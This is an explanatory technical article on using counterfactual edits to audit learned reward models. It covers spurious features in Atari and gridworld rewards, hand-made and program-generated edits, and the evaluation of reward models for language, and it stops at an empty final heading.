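# Counterfactual state edits for probing what a learned reward responds to

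## What a learned reward is and what an edited input tests

A learned reward is a neural network trained on data to output a number for how good a situation or a piece of text is. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out behaviour and keeps what brings a high reward. Researchers call the resulting behaviour a policy. If the network has learned to score the wrong thing, a policy trained on it may do the wrong thing. Counterfactual state edits are one way to find out beforehand. Each edit is a deliberate change to the network's input, meant to alter one thing and leave the rest alone. For example, a researcher might remove an object from a game screen or lengthen an answer, then check whether the score changes.

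### Where learned rewards come from

In many video games, a programmer can write the reward in one line by giving a point for every point scored. The reward is harder to write for other tasks, such as the examples Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. It would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that raises the score without doing what anybody wanted. They instead fitted a reward to human judgements and trained the policy on that.

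Language model training now has the same split. According to Yin, Fu and colleagues in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), developers mostly use a rule-based program to check answers in mathematics, and a learned reward to rate open-ended conversation, which has no reference answer. A learned reward that scores text is usually called a "reward model". On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, a small model that they trained on chat prompts with a reward model reached a win rate of 61.2%, while the versions they trained only with answer-checkers reached at most 35.1%. So learned rewards matter most on tasks without a reference answer, where their mistakes are also hardest to notice.

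A reward network can be trained in two ways. The first is regression on known reward values, in which researchers run a policy, record what happened and the true reward, and train the network to predict that reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this for small grid worlds and Atari games in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. This is a research setup, since someone who already has the true reward doesn't need a learned copy. The labels contain no human error, and researchers can compare the learned reward with the true one.

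The second route needs only comparisons. People see two items, A and B, and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns scores into choice probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring item's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Their items were video clips one or two seconds long, and r was the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. For text, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human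 Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which a small linear layer converts a language model's internal state at the last token of the answer into one number.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Each text comparison is also between two answers to the same prompt, so the network could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the training loss. This makes an edit to the answer easier to interpret than an edit to the prompt.

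What an editor can change depends on what the network takes as input. Three forms cover most cases:

| Form | Input | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| R(s′) | the state after a move, such as a game screen | blank out part of the screen |
| R(s, a, s′) | the state before, the action, and the state after | remove an object from the state after |
| r(prompt, response) | a request and the answer to it | lengthen the answer |

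The Atari rewards of Michaud and colleagues had the form R(s′), but each s′ was a stack of the four latest frames, so it contained some information about motion. Their grid-world reward had the form R(s, s′), which leaves out the action. An edit can also replace a whole stretch of behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) gives the example of a car that receives +4 for driving straight and +2 in an alternative where it swerves. A viewer can guess from the pair that the reward penalises swerving.

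### Spurious features and the limits of a test set

A spurious feature is one that the learned reward uses because it correlated with reward in the training data, even though it is not what makes an outcome good. The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which a network learns to copy a human driver from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict the driver's actions well by braking when the light is on. This is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. Michaud and colleagues apply the example to rewards, where the network learns to give positive reward to braking when the light is on, although the light is not why the human braked.

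Suppose one network rewards a pressed brake pedal and another rewards a lit indicator. In recordings from a working car, the light is on only when the pedal is down and off only when it is up, so the two networks agree. Held-out test data come from the same recordings, so even a million more examples would not tell the networks apart. That would take cases where the pedal is pressed but the light is off, or the light is on but the pedal is up, and ordinary driving rarely produces them.

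In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to about 52,000 comparisons on each of three simulated robot tasks. In one task, Reacher, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of the test pairs correctly, but a policy trained on it reached the target 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm mostly folded up and spun instead. The learned reward averaged 45.0 for the spinning policy and 3.4 for the good policy, so the policy training had worked and the problem was in the learned reward.

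The error in their feeding task was less obvious. Most of the recorded attempts brought the spoon to the patient's mouth from the front, so the learned reward relied on a suitable feature, the distance between spoon and mouth, but used the signed distance instead of the absolute distance. It therefore rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. An edit that only moved the spoon around in front of the face would not have revealed this error.

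Michaud and colleagues inspected the reward directly instead of training a policy and watching what it does. One reason was that when a policy fails, an observer often cannot tell whether the reward was wrong or the training algorithm failed to optimise a good one. Tien and colleagues could tell only because they had a policy trained on the true reward for comparison, which nobody has outside a simulator.

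The other reason is that aims may be simpler than the means of reaching them. Michaud and colleagues borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. The researchers expected agents to become more capable and harder to understand while human objectives stayed about as complicated as they are, so the advantage of inspecting rewards would grow.

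This was a conjecture, and reward models for text give some reason to doubt it. In the main experiments of Yin and colleagues, the reward model had 8 billion parameters and the policy had 4 billion. They also tried reward models of 3 and 4 billion, which is still about the size of the policy. Even if the aim is simple, the network that encodes it can evidently be as hard to interpret as the policy. But a reward model outputs one number per input, and anyone who can run it can change the input and compute the number again.

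### The reward difference, and two questions to ask with it

The basic measurement is the reward difference:

Δ = R(edited input) − R(original input).

In the car example, the editor keeps the pedal pressed, paints out the light, and scores the image again. If Δ is near zero, the reward did not depend on the light in that image, whereas a large drop in the score means that it did. In causal inference, this edit is called an intervention because it sets one variable directly, breaking its link to the variables that normally change with it. Each Δ describes one input. Averaging Δ over many inputs, with everything but the chosen attribute held fixed, gives the average treatment effect.

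An editor who computes Δ has chosen a change and wants to know its effect. It is also possible to start from the other end, fix the output one would like to see, and look for the smallest change that produces it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had this in mind when they proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. Their example is a person who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. To find such a statement they keep the network f fixed and search over inputs x′ for the one that minimises

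λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output they want, d measures the distance from the original input x, and λ rises until the output is close enough to y′.

The smallest change can mislead someone who is auditing a reward. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' grades from test scores, earlier grades and race, then looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average predicted grade. The change included race for black students but not for white students. They warned that this was not evidence that race had no effect on the white students' predictions, because such an explanation describes only some of the dependencies. They also noted that, for images, the search tends to produce inputs slightly outside the space of real pictures. For game screens, it is therefore usually safer to begin with a change that a person can name.

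Some methods record both the size of an effect and whether it reverses a choice. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) strip surface properties such as formatting or verbosity from the chosen answer in a pair and recompute its lead over the rejected one. They record both the absolute change in the lead and whether the lead has turned negative. A fall from 0.2 to −0.1 reverses the ranking even though it is much smaller than a fall from 5 to 2, which does not. Liu, Miao and colleagues do not consider longer or better formatted answers necessarily harmful if the preference holds steady once those properties are removed.

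### When a sensitivity counts as an error

A reward difference shows that the network is sensitive to something the edit changed, but not that this sensitivity is a mistake. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. A language model gave a muddled answer to the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", and a reward model scored it at 0.297. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly." to the start of the answer raised the score to 3.031. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would pick the edited answer over the original about 94% of the time, and most people would surely make the same choice.

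Another of their edits is harder to judge. The prompt includes a statement that FM systems are used for entertainment and a question about what is used for entertainment. The answer "FM system" scored −1.820. With "According to the statement" in front, it scored −0.621. Naming the source may improve the answer, or the reward model may just favor the phrase. The edit also changed "system" to "systems". This is an off-target change, one the editor did not set out to make, and it may account for some of the gain.

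To call a learned reward's sensitivity wrong, we need a standard from outside the network. In a game or simulator, that standard can be the true reward, and we can compare how the two rewards change under the same edit. This is the clearest standard, but people train learned rewards because they can't write down the true one.

The next option is human judgement. de Haan and colleagues point out that switching the brake light on or off would not change an expert driver's braking, which shows that the light should have no effect on the decision to brake. People are slower than programs and make mistakes; Christiano and colleagues assumed that their raters answered at random 10% of the time. For large numbers of text edits, researchers therefore often use a judge model, which is a language model prompted to make the decision. For example, He and colleagues used one to help identify sensitivities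 that seemed unrelated to the substance of an answer. A judge model is cheap to run and can run continuously, but it also learned from human text and ratings, so it may have the same fault it is meant to detect.

### Finding something to edit

Before editing an input, a researcher needs a guess about what the reward responds to, and saliency maps are a common source of such guesses. A saliency map shows which parts of an input a network's output is sensitive to. The usual kind uses the gradient of the reward with respect to each input value, ∂R/∂(s, a, s′), which takes a single backward pass to compute. The gradient measures how the reward would respond to a very small change in each pixel, but the response to a large change may be different.

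An occlusion map takes more computation and actually changes the input. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that Michaud and colleagues later applied to rewards. This method blurs one small patch of the screen, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the whole image. Blurring the patch around a ball makes the ball's position uncertain and avoids the hard edges that a grey square would add.

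Michaud and colleagues used both kinds of map to form hypotheses about what a reward was computing. They tested these hypotheses with inputs they built by hand, which took longer than making the maps but gave them more information.

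## Hand-made edits in a gridworld and in Atari games

Michaud and colleagues' 2020 paper is the founding study of hand-made edits to learned rewards. Wehner and colleagues, who later wrote a program to generate whole trajectories for the same purpose, called it the closest earlier work to their own. The study is now dated, because its networks were small, scored images from simple games, and did not learn from people. They learned by regression on the true reward, using transitions from an expert policy.

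A reward learned from perfect labels should be more faithful than one learned from human judgements, which are noisy and often biased, so reward learning can probably produce worse mistakes than the ones below. These mistakes are easy to study, though, because the true reward gives the correct output for every edit.

### Three edits to a goal block

The gridworld is an 11×11 greyscale image in which an agent moves towards a goal block. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it covers the block, and 0 otherwise. In the CoinFlipGoal version, the block appears at random in either the top left or the bottom right corner at the start of each episode. The learned reward, R(s, s′), takes as input the images from before and after a move.

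The game's code checks whether the agent, in s′, is standing on a cell that contained a goal block in s. It needs the earlier image because the agent hides the block by standing on it. The researchers computed gradients for six transitions and found, to their surprise, that the learned reward was far more sensitive to the pixels of s′ than to those of s, which did not fit the game's rule. They conjectured that the network had learned a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise.

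In CoinFlipGoal the two rules always agree, because there is only one goal block and it goes out of view only when the agent covers it. To tell the rules apart, the researchers made three unusual states by hand. When they removed the goal block, the network output about 1, as if the agent had just reached the goal, although the true reward was 0. With two goal blocks and the agent on one of them, the output was about 0, although the true reward was 1. With many goal blocks and the agent again on one, the output was a large negative number, although the true reward was still 1.

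They also ran the same network, without retraining it, in a second environment, TwoGoals, which has a goal in both corners. The table compares all the outputs with three rules. The researchers did not propose the last rule, 1 − n, where n is the number of goal blocks visible in s′.

| Situation | Goals visible in s′ | True reward | Conjecture (any goal visible: 0) | 1 − n | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
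| CoinFlipGoal, agent elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| CoinFlipGoal, agent on the goal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Edit: no goal at all | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Edit: two goals, agent on one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Edit: many goals, agent on one | many | 1 | 0 | far below 0 | large negative |
| TwoGoals, agent on a goal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| TwoGoals, agent elsewhere | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | slightly negative |

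The first two edits refute the game's rule and are consistent with the conjecture. They cannot distinguish the conjecture from 1 − n, because those two rules differ only when at least two goals are visible. The third edit shows at least two goals, and it refutes the conjecture because the network's output falls below 0, which a yes/no rule never allows. Michaud and colleagues revised their description to say that the network gives negative reward when goal blocks are present, instead of positive reward when they are absent.

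A score that falls as more goals become visible fits all three edits. It also fits the order of the outputs in TwoGoals, which are about 0 with one goal visible and slightly lower with two. But the formula 1 − n, where n is the number of visible goals, predicts −1 with two goals, which is too low to be called "slightly negative" for a network trained on rewards of 0 and 1. So the first visible goal lowers the score by about 1, and the second lowers it only a little.

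Small drops could still add up to a large negative number. If each goal after the first lowered the output by 0.1, thirty of them would bring it down to −3. Position may also matter. During training, goal blocks had appeared in only two cells. A grid with many goals must have some in other cells, where the training data did not constrain the network's output. To separate the effects of number and position, one could add blocks one at a time, then repeat the series with the same number of blocks in different cells.

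TwoGoals is also a useful check on the hand-made edits, because the edit with two goals, one of them reached, shows the situation an agent there is in whenever it reaches a goal. The learned reward's outputs match in the two cases. Even so, a policy trained on that reward did almost as well in TwoGoals as one trained on the true reward.

### The score display in Seaquest and Breakout

For the Atari games, the four stacked frames were 84×84 greyscale images, and the network's target was 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise. The researchers made occlusion maps for two games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the learned reward was most sensitive to the area around the ball. This is sensible because a point is due when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that shoots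 enemies and picks up divers, the learned reward was most consistently sensitive to the score display.

Breakout also displays a score. The difference comes from when each game updates its display. In Seaquest the new score is already on the screen in s′, the state whose reward the network has to predict, while in Breakout it appears one time step later. A network for Seaquest can therefore compare the latest frame with the earlier ones in the stack and output 1 if the digits have just changed, even if it can't read them. In Breakout this comparison gives the wrong answer, because the reward is usually back to 0 by the time the digits change.

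The researchers tested this by removing the score display from both games and recording the already trained networks' predictions over time. The Breakout reward was unaffected and still gave 0 or 1 at the right moments, but the Seaquest reward became far noisier.

This confirms that the Seaquest network depended on the display, but the noise is a little puzzling. If the network had only detected changes in the digits, its output should have stayed flat without them. Perhaps it combined the display with other parts of the screen. Or perhaps the empty strip disrupted it, since every Seaquest screen it was trained on had a score. The Breakout result doesn't rule out the second explanation, because changing that area wouldn't disrupt a network that makes little use of it. Freezing the display at one number would help, because it would keep the digits on the screen but stop them changing.

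Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already made a set of edits like this, though for a policy instead of a reward. Their game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, and the displayed score was often as salient to the policy as the player's own figure. They edited the display in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps;
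- fixing it at one number for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They followed play for 1,000 time steps and averaged the results over 50 samples. All four edits changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the harm was clearest when the displayed scores followed no order. A steadily wrong score apparently did less damage than an erratic one, a difference that deleting the display could not have shown.

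### Hiding the score before training

Michaud and colleagues concluded that anyone testing a reward learning method on Atari games should remove the score display. Otherwise the network may be able to predict the reward from the display without learning anything complicated about the game. That would make the method look better than it is, because real tasks usually have no such display.

The advice was sound but not new. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black background in all seven of their Atari games, because a network could in theory infer the reward from it trivially. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. They stopped signaling to the agent when it lost a life or an episode ended, since that would also have revealed something about the task. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations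 in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues blacked out the score for the same reason.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, went further by hiding the score and the number of lives in every game, and in Seaquest also the oxygen meter and the number of divers found. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, learned a reward for Enduro but did not describe hiding the score. They also listed the current score among the things a good summary of a Pong screen should contain. Two of these three researchers went on to write the 2020 study.

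Earlier researchers hid the score display because a network might use it. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues provided evidence for this concern by showing one network that used the display and one that did not, and they explained the difference. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) reports that reward models for Atari often focus mainly on the score. Its method also hides the score, masking every pixel related to it both when training the reward and when using it.

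The Breakout result does not show that the score can safely be left visible in that game. The network in that experiment had to predict the reward at each step, so a score display that lagged by one step was of little use. Brown and colleagues instead trained a network to compare two stretches of play, each 50 to 100 observations long, and give a higher total reward to the one from the better game. A larger number on the screen is an excellent clue for that comparison, even if it appears one step late. They said they were worried that the network would only look at the score and pick up on something like its number of digits.

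Deciding what else to hide takes judgement. In Enduro, Brown and colleagues masked the lower half of the dashboard to hide the car's position in the race, but their maps still showed the learned reward responding to the odometer, which also measures progress. In Seaquest, hiding the oxygen meter removes information that a good player needs. The people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues were told to treat running out of air as very bad, and this is hard for a network to learn when the meter is hidden.

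An edit can also introduce a new feature. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents partly on recordings of an expert, and found by accident that the black patch was in a slightly different place in the recordings than in the agent's own games. In the games that relied most on the recordings, this small misalignment reduced the agent's score to zero. The misalignment affected the policy, not the reward, but a learned reward takes the same kind of image, so an editor who blanks out part of a screen should blank out exactly the same part every time.

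Michaud and colleagues believed that they were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions, but Brown and colleagues' maps of learned Atari rewards had appeared the year before. To make the maps, Brown and colleagues covered each 3×3 patch with the game's background colour and recorded the absolute change in predicted reward. In Seaquest, with the score hidden, the reward responded mainly to nearby enemies and the submarine. In Breakout, it responded mostly to the remaining bricks and less to the ball and paddle. The Breakout result differs from that of Michaud and colleagues in 2020, probably because a network that ranks stretches of play has to track how far the game has progressed, while one that predicts single points has to track when the ball will hit. Brown and colleagues took their maps as a sign that the networks had learned relevant features, but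 did not test this with edited screens, a step the 2020 study added.

### From a map to a test

The gridworld and Atari experiments both use an observation to form a conjecture about the reward network, then test it by editing the input and comparing the network's outputs before and after the edit. An observation such as a saliency map identifies part of the input, for instance s′ or the score display, but doesn't show how the network uses the information there.

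The conjecture has to fill that gap and be specific enough to be wrong. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing policies and found 46 claims, only 3 of which came with further or more direct experimental evidence. Some could not be tested at all. One claim was that the agent in a submarine game like Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that the agent had not made this mistake. They recommended stating every claim in a fixed form: a certain thing is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For a learned reward, the last part can be a number. For example, "If a goal is visible in s′, the output is 0" specifies what the network should output for any grid someone draws.

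The edit should then be one for which the conjecture and its rivals predict different numbers. In the gridworld, removing the goal was a good way to test the game's rule against the conjecture, but it could not distinguish the conjecture from 1 − n. Writing down the rival rules before making the edit helps avoid a series of edits that all confirm the same thing.

An editor also has to check what else changed. Atrey and colleagues call an edit with off-target changes a "fat-hand" intervention. They also distinguish editing the pixels from editing the game's underlying state. Painting over a score changes the picture while the game keeps counting, so it may produce a screen the game would never draw. If the editor changes the state and lets the game draw the screen, the picture at least follows the game's drawing rules.

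The most informative edits for the comparison are those that should not change the reward. For example, an edit can add a second goal elsewhere in a transition where the agent has just reached the only goal. The true reward is 1 before and after the edit, a difference of 0. The learned reward falls from about 1 to about 0, so Δ is about −1, and all of that change is error.

Researchers who test policies have a similar problem, since a policy may do badly in an edited game only because the game has become harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore concentrated on edits that make a game simpler or leave it about as hard for people. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a policy can infer the ball's height from the paddle's position. The edit makes the opponent stand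 still after returning the ball. When Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested this edit in *HackAtari*, a trained agent's average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, while human players' average hardly changed, from −13.7 to −12.2. Agents trained on the edited game reached 18.1, so it was still easy to win.

### What an edit costs

Michaud and colleagues did not report how long their hand-made inputs took to make, but the time depends mostly on the kind of edit. A gridworld transition is two images of 121 cells each, and adding a goal means changing the value of one cell in each image. Removing a score display means filling in one rectangle, which is the same for every frame of the game. In both cases, most of the effort goes into thinking of the edit.

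Changing how an object behaves in an Atari game is much harder, because the source code is not public. Delfosse and colleagues do it by overwriting the game's memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 makes every car black. Someone has to find the right cells first, and the obvious candidate may be wrong. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but only editing cell 21 works, because the program doesn't use the value in cell 50 and overwrites it at the next time step. Making the opponent motionless takes more work, because the edit must also track the ball to determine when the paddle should stop.

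The edits only have to be made by hand once. The first version of HackAtari, in 2024, had 50 variations of 16 games. A year later, Blüml and colleagues counted more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. The memory changes add negligible running time. Both papers used the variations to test policies, but an Atari reward of the form R(s′) takes the same stacks of frames as a policy, so a researcher could now run a learned reward on dozens of edited games without making any edits by hand. The main remaining work would be determining what the true reward should be in each game.

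Hand-made edits can also be worth the effort because they can improve the reward. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) introduces FERRET, which learns features for a robot's reward from changes to the scene as well as from the robot's movements. An earlier method, FERL, could not learn features that can be separated from spurious correlations only by changing the scene. In CoinFlipGoal, the equivalent would be adding the grids with no goal and with two goals to the training data, along with their correct rewards.

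### What so few edits can establish

One edit is enough to refute a rule, and the output of about 1 for a grid with no goal showed that the network had not learned the game's rule. Establishing what the network does instead is much harder. The conjecture passed two tests and failed the third. Its natural replacement, 1 − n, fits all three edits except for the size of the output in TwoGoals.

None of the three edits changed s alone, so the claim that the network makes little use of the earlier image is still supported only by the gradients. A simple test would be to take a transition in which the agent has just reached the goal and erase the goal block from s, leaving s′ as it is. Under the game's rule, the reward would drop from 1 to 0, because there was never a goal on that cell. If the network uses only s′, its output would stay at about 1.

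These results describe particular trained networks. Another network trained on the same CoinFlipGoal data would have to give about the same outputs on ordinary transitions, but its outputs on grids with two visible goals could be quite different, because the data contain no such grids. One example is enough to show that regression on perfect labels can produce a rule that differs from the true one, but not to show how often this happens.

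When edits reveal no problems, the evidence is weaker still. Michaud and colleagues warned that their methods might give a false sense of security, since they can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to. Hand-made edits can test only a tiny fraction of possible states. An 11×11 grid where any cell may contain a goal block has 2¹²¹ possible arrangements of goals, or about 2.7 × 10³⁶, before counting the agent's possible positions.

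## States and trajectories generated by a program

Every edit described so far tests a person's guess about what the learned reward responds to. Making such edits by hand takes time and is unlikely to reveal a fault that nobody suspected. A program can generate thousands of altered cases, compute the reward difference for each, and keep the ones that seem most worth showing to a person. Someone still has to define what makes a case worth showing.

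### Pairs of trajectories

In 2024, Wehner and colleagues wrote a program of this kind that changes what the agent does and leaves the picture alone. It takes a recording of a policy, goes back to some moment in it, and makes the agent act differently from there. The result, called a counterfactual trajectory explanation, consists of a stretch of the original recording, an alternative stretch that starts in the same state, and the learned reward's average per step over each stretch. The car that swerves instead of driving straight is an example.

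Many behaviours take several steps, so a pair of trajectories can show things that one edited frame cannot. The test environment was a gridworld of a burning building, where an agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people and use a fire extinguisher. The true reward is 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step at the extinguisher. An edited frame could show how much the learned reward gives for standing at the extinguisher, and a pair of trajectories could show whether that reward is higher when the agent walks away from a person to get there.

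The alternatives are also reachable, because the simulator produces every state in them by carrying out legal actions. This avoids the objection that a state would never occur, which could be raised against a hand-drawn grid full of goals. But using only legal actions limits what the search can find. In CoinFlipGoal, no search over actions would have exposed the network's simpler rule, because no action can remove the goal block or add a second one.

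The two trajectories in a pair also differ in more than one way. Since both start in the same state, the different actions must have caused the difference in reward. But after a few steps, the agent in one trajectory may be both closer to a person and further from a wall, and the pair does not show which of these affected the reward.

### Six criteria for a useful pair

A single recording has a huge number of possible alternatives, and most of them would teach a viewer very little. Wehner and colleagues collected nine criteria from earlier research on explanations. Their method meets three of these automatically, and they turned the other six into numbers:

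| Criterion | What the program measures | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | absolute difference between the two average rewards | large |
| Proximity | distance between the trajectories, based on the agent's position, its actions and the people still in danger | small |
| Diversity | difference from earlier pairs in length, starting time and direction of the reward change | large |
| State importance | how strongly the policy favours some actions in the starting state | strong |
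| Realisticness | average reward of the alternative minus that of the original | large |
| Sparsity | combined length of the two trajectories | short |

The program scales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and uses their weighted sum as the quality of the pair. The weights matter because the criteria conflict. For example, large reward differences tend to come from trajectories that are long and unlike each other.

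The measure of realisticness is a little odd, since it is the learned reward of the alternative trajectory minus that of the original. The reasoning is that a policy trained on the learned reward would tend to produce trajectories that score well on it. Validity is the absolute value of the same difference, so the two criteria together favour alternatives that score higher than what the policy did. These alternatives are useful in an audit because they show behaviour that the learned reward encourages but the policy has not adopted.

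The formula for state importance also seems to be wrong. The criterion is meant to pick states where the policy strongly favours some actions, but the printed formula, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is the policy's entropy, which is highest where all actions are equally likely. If the code follows the formula, the program favoured the opposite kind of state from the one intended.

### How the program searches

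The simpler of the two search algorithms is called Deviate and Continue. It works as follows:

1. Take a state from the recording as the starting point.
2. Sample actions from the policy until one leads to a different state from the recorded one. Do this for three steps.
3. Let the policy carry on from there, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step.
4. Cut the original to the same length and compute the quality of the pair.
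5. Repeat this for every state in the recording and keep the best pair.

The other algorithm adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in programs that play Go. It also tries every starting state, but it builds the alternative one action at a time, aiming for high quality throughout. To choose an action, it picks a promising branch of the tree, extends it by one step, and finishes the trajectory with random actions. It then computes the quality of the resulting pair and updates its estimates for the branch. After ten rounds, it takes the action with the best estimate and repeats the search from the new state. The available actions include ending the trajectory.

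Wehner and colleagues compared both with a baseline that picks a random starting state and acts at random. Each algorithm produced 1,000 pairs, with new random weights for each pair:

| | Tree search | Deviate and Continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Average starting step, out of 75 | 21 | 20 | 43 |

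Tree search took about four hours to generate its 1,000 pairs, which is practical in a small gridworld but might not be in a slower simulator. Its trajectories averaged less than three steps. This weakens the argument that trajectories reveal long-term plans, because an agent cannot do much in three steps unless it is already next to a person or the extinguisher.

### A network in place of a human reader

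Wehner and colleagues tested whether the pairs were informative by training a second neural network as a stand-in for a person trying to understand the learned reward. That reward came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, here 1,000 trajectories by an expert policy. For each trajectory, the stand-in received 46 hand-written features, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the extinguisher. It trained on 800 pairs to predict the average reward of each trajectory and the difference between the two averages.

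The test used 600 unseen pairs from all three algorithms and measured the correlation between the stand-in's predictions and the learned reward. Stand-ins trained on pairs from tree search did best, those trained on Deviate and Continue were significantly worse, and those trained on random pairs were far behind. But no correlation was above 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in reward. This may be partly because this learned reward was noisy and often gave different outputs for situations that looked alike.

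The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the learner. With a linear model instead of the neural network, correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and Deviate and Continue beat tree search. Every condition used pairs with a shared starting state, so the experiment compared ways of choosing pairs but did not test whether a learner learns more from such pairs than from the same number of unrelated trajectories.

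To see which criteria mattered, the researchers generated pairs with 30 random sets of weights and trained stand-ins on each. The weight on validity correlated most strongly with how much the stand-in learned. Realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance correlated moderately, and sparsity's correlation was near zero or negative. The most informative set still gave sparsity a weight of 0.85, along with 0.98 for both validity and proximity. The researchers thought the high sparsity weight might be due to chance, since they tried only 30 sets.

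This ranking should not be applied to people, whom the study did not test. A neural network can use 46 features at once, and large reward differences help it by providing a wider range of values to learn from. Short and similar trajectories may matter much more for a person, who can compare only a few things at a time and is unlikely to study 800 pairs.

### Game frames from a generative model

A program can also search for a changed picture, as work on Atari games has done to explain policies. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest change to a screen that would make a policy choose a different action. In one Space Invaders example, the policy moved left and fired on the original screen but moved right on the generated one, which had one fewer enemy.

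One method trains an encoder to compress each screen into 16 numbers and a generator to redraw the screen from those numbers and the policy's action probabilities. It also trains a third network to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and trains the encoder to make that prediction impossible. Information about the action can then reach the generator only through the probabilities, so changing them should change the parts of the screen related to the action.

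The new probabilities have to be ones that the policy might really produce. The program therefore takes the policy's internal state, compresses it to a point z₀, and looks for a nearby point z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′)),

where π(z, a′) is the probability of the desired action a′ at that point. The first term keeps the change small and the second makes the desired action likely. The generator then redraws the original screen using the probabilities at z.

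Thirty people rated the realism of generated and real frames on a scale from 1 to 6. Generated frames averaged 4.00 and real ones 4.97. Some generated frames were impossible, such as a Seaquest screen with two submarines. Generated frames were still useful in a second study, where participants had to tell a normal Space Invaders policy from one that could not see its own ship. After watching videos, 17 of 30 participants chose correctly, and after seeing generated frames, 27 did. Participants learned less from realistic frames with many changes than from these small changes that looked slightly wrong. In another group of 30, participants saw the closest real frame in which the policy acted differently, taken from 25 million steps of play, and correct answers fell from 19 to 14. Even the closest real frames often differed from the original in many ways, and in one of them the ship had moved,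 which hid the flaw.

A weakness of this method is that nothing in its training directly requires the new frame to change the policy's action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, found that its frames produced the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases. They instead grouped recorded frames by the action the policy chose, and trained a generator to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another, as image translation programs turn horses into zebras. The generator learns to produce frames that look real, that a classifier assigns to the desired group, and that can be translated back into the original. This raised the success rate to between 46% and 70%, for policies with five or six actions. Many frames still failed, so anyone using this kind of method should run each frame through the original network before drawing conclusions from it.

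### What would change for a reward

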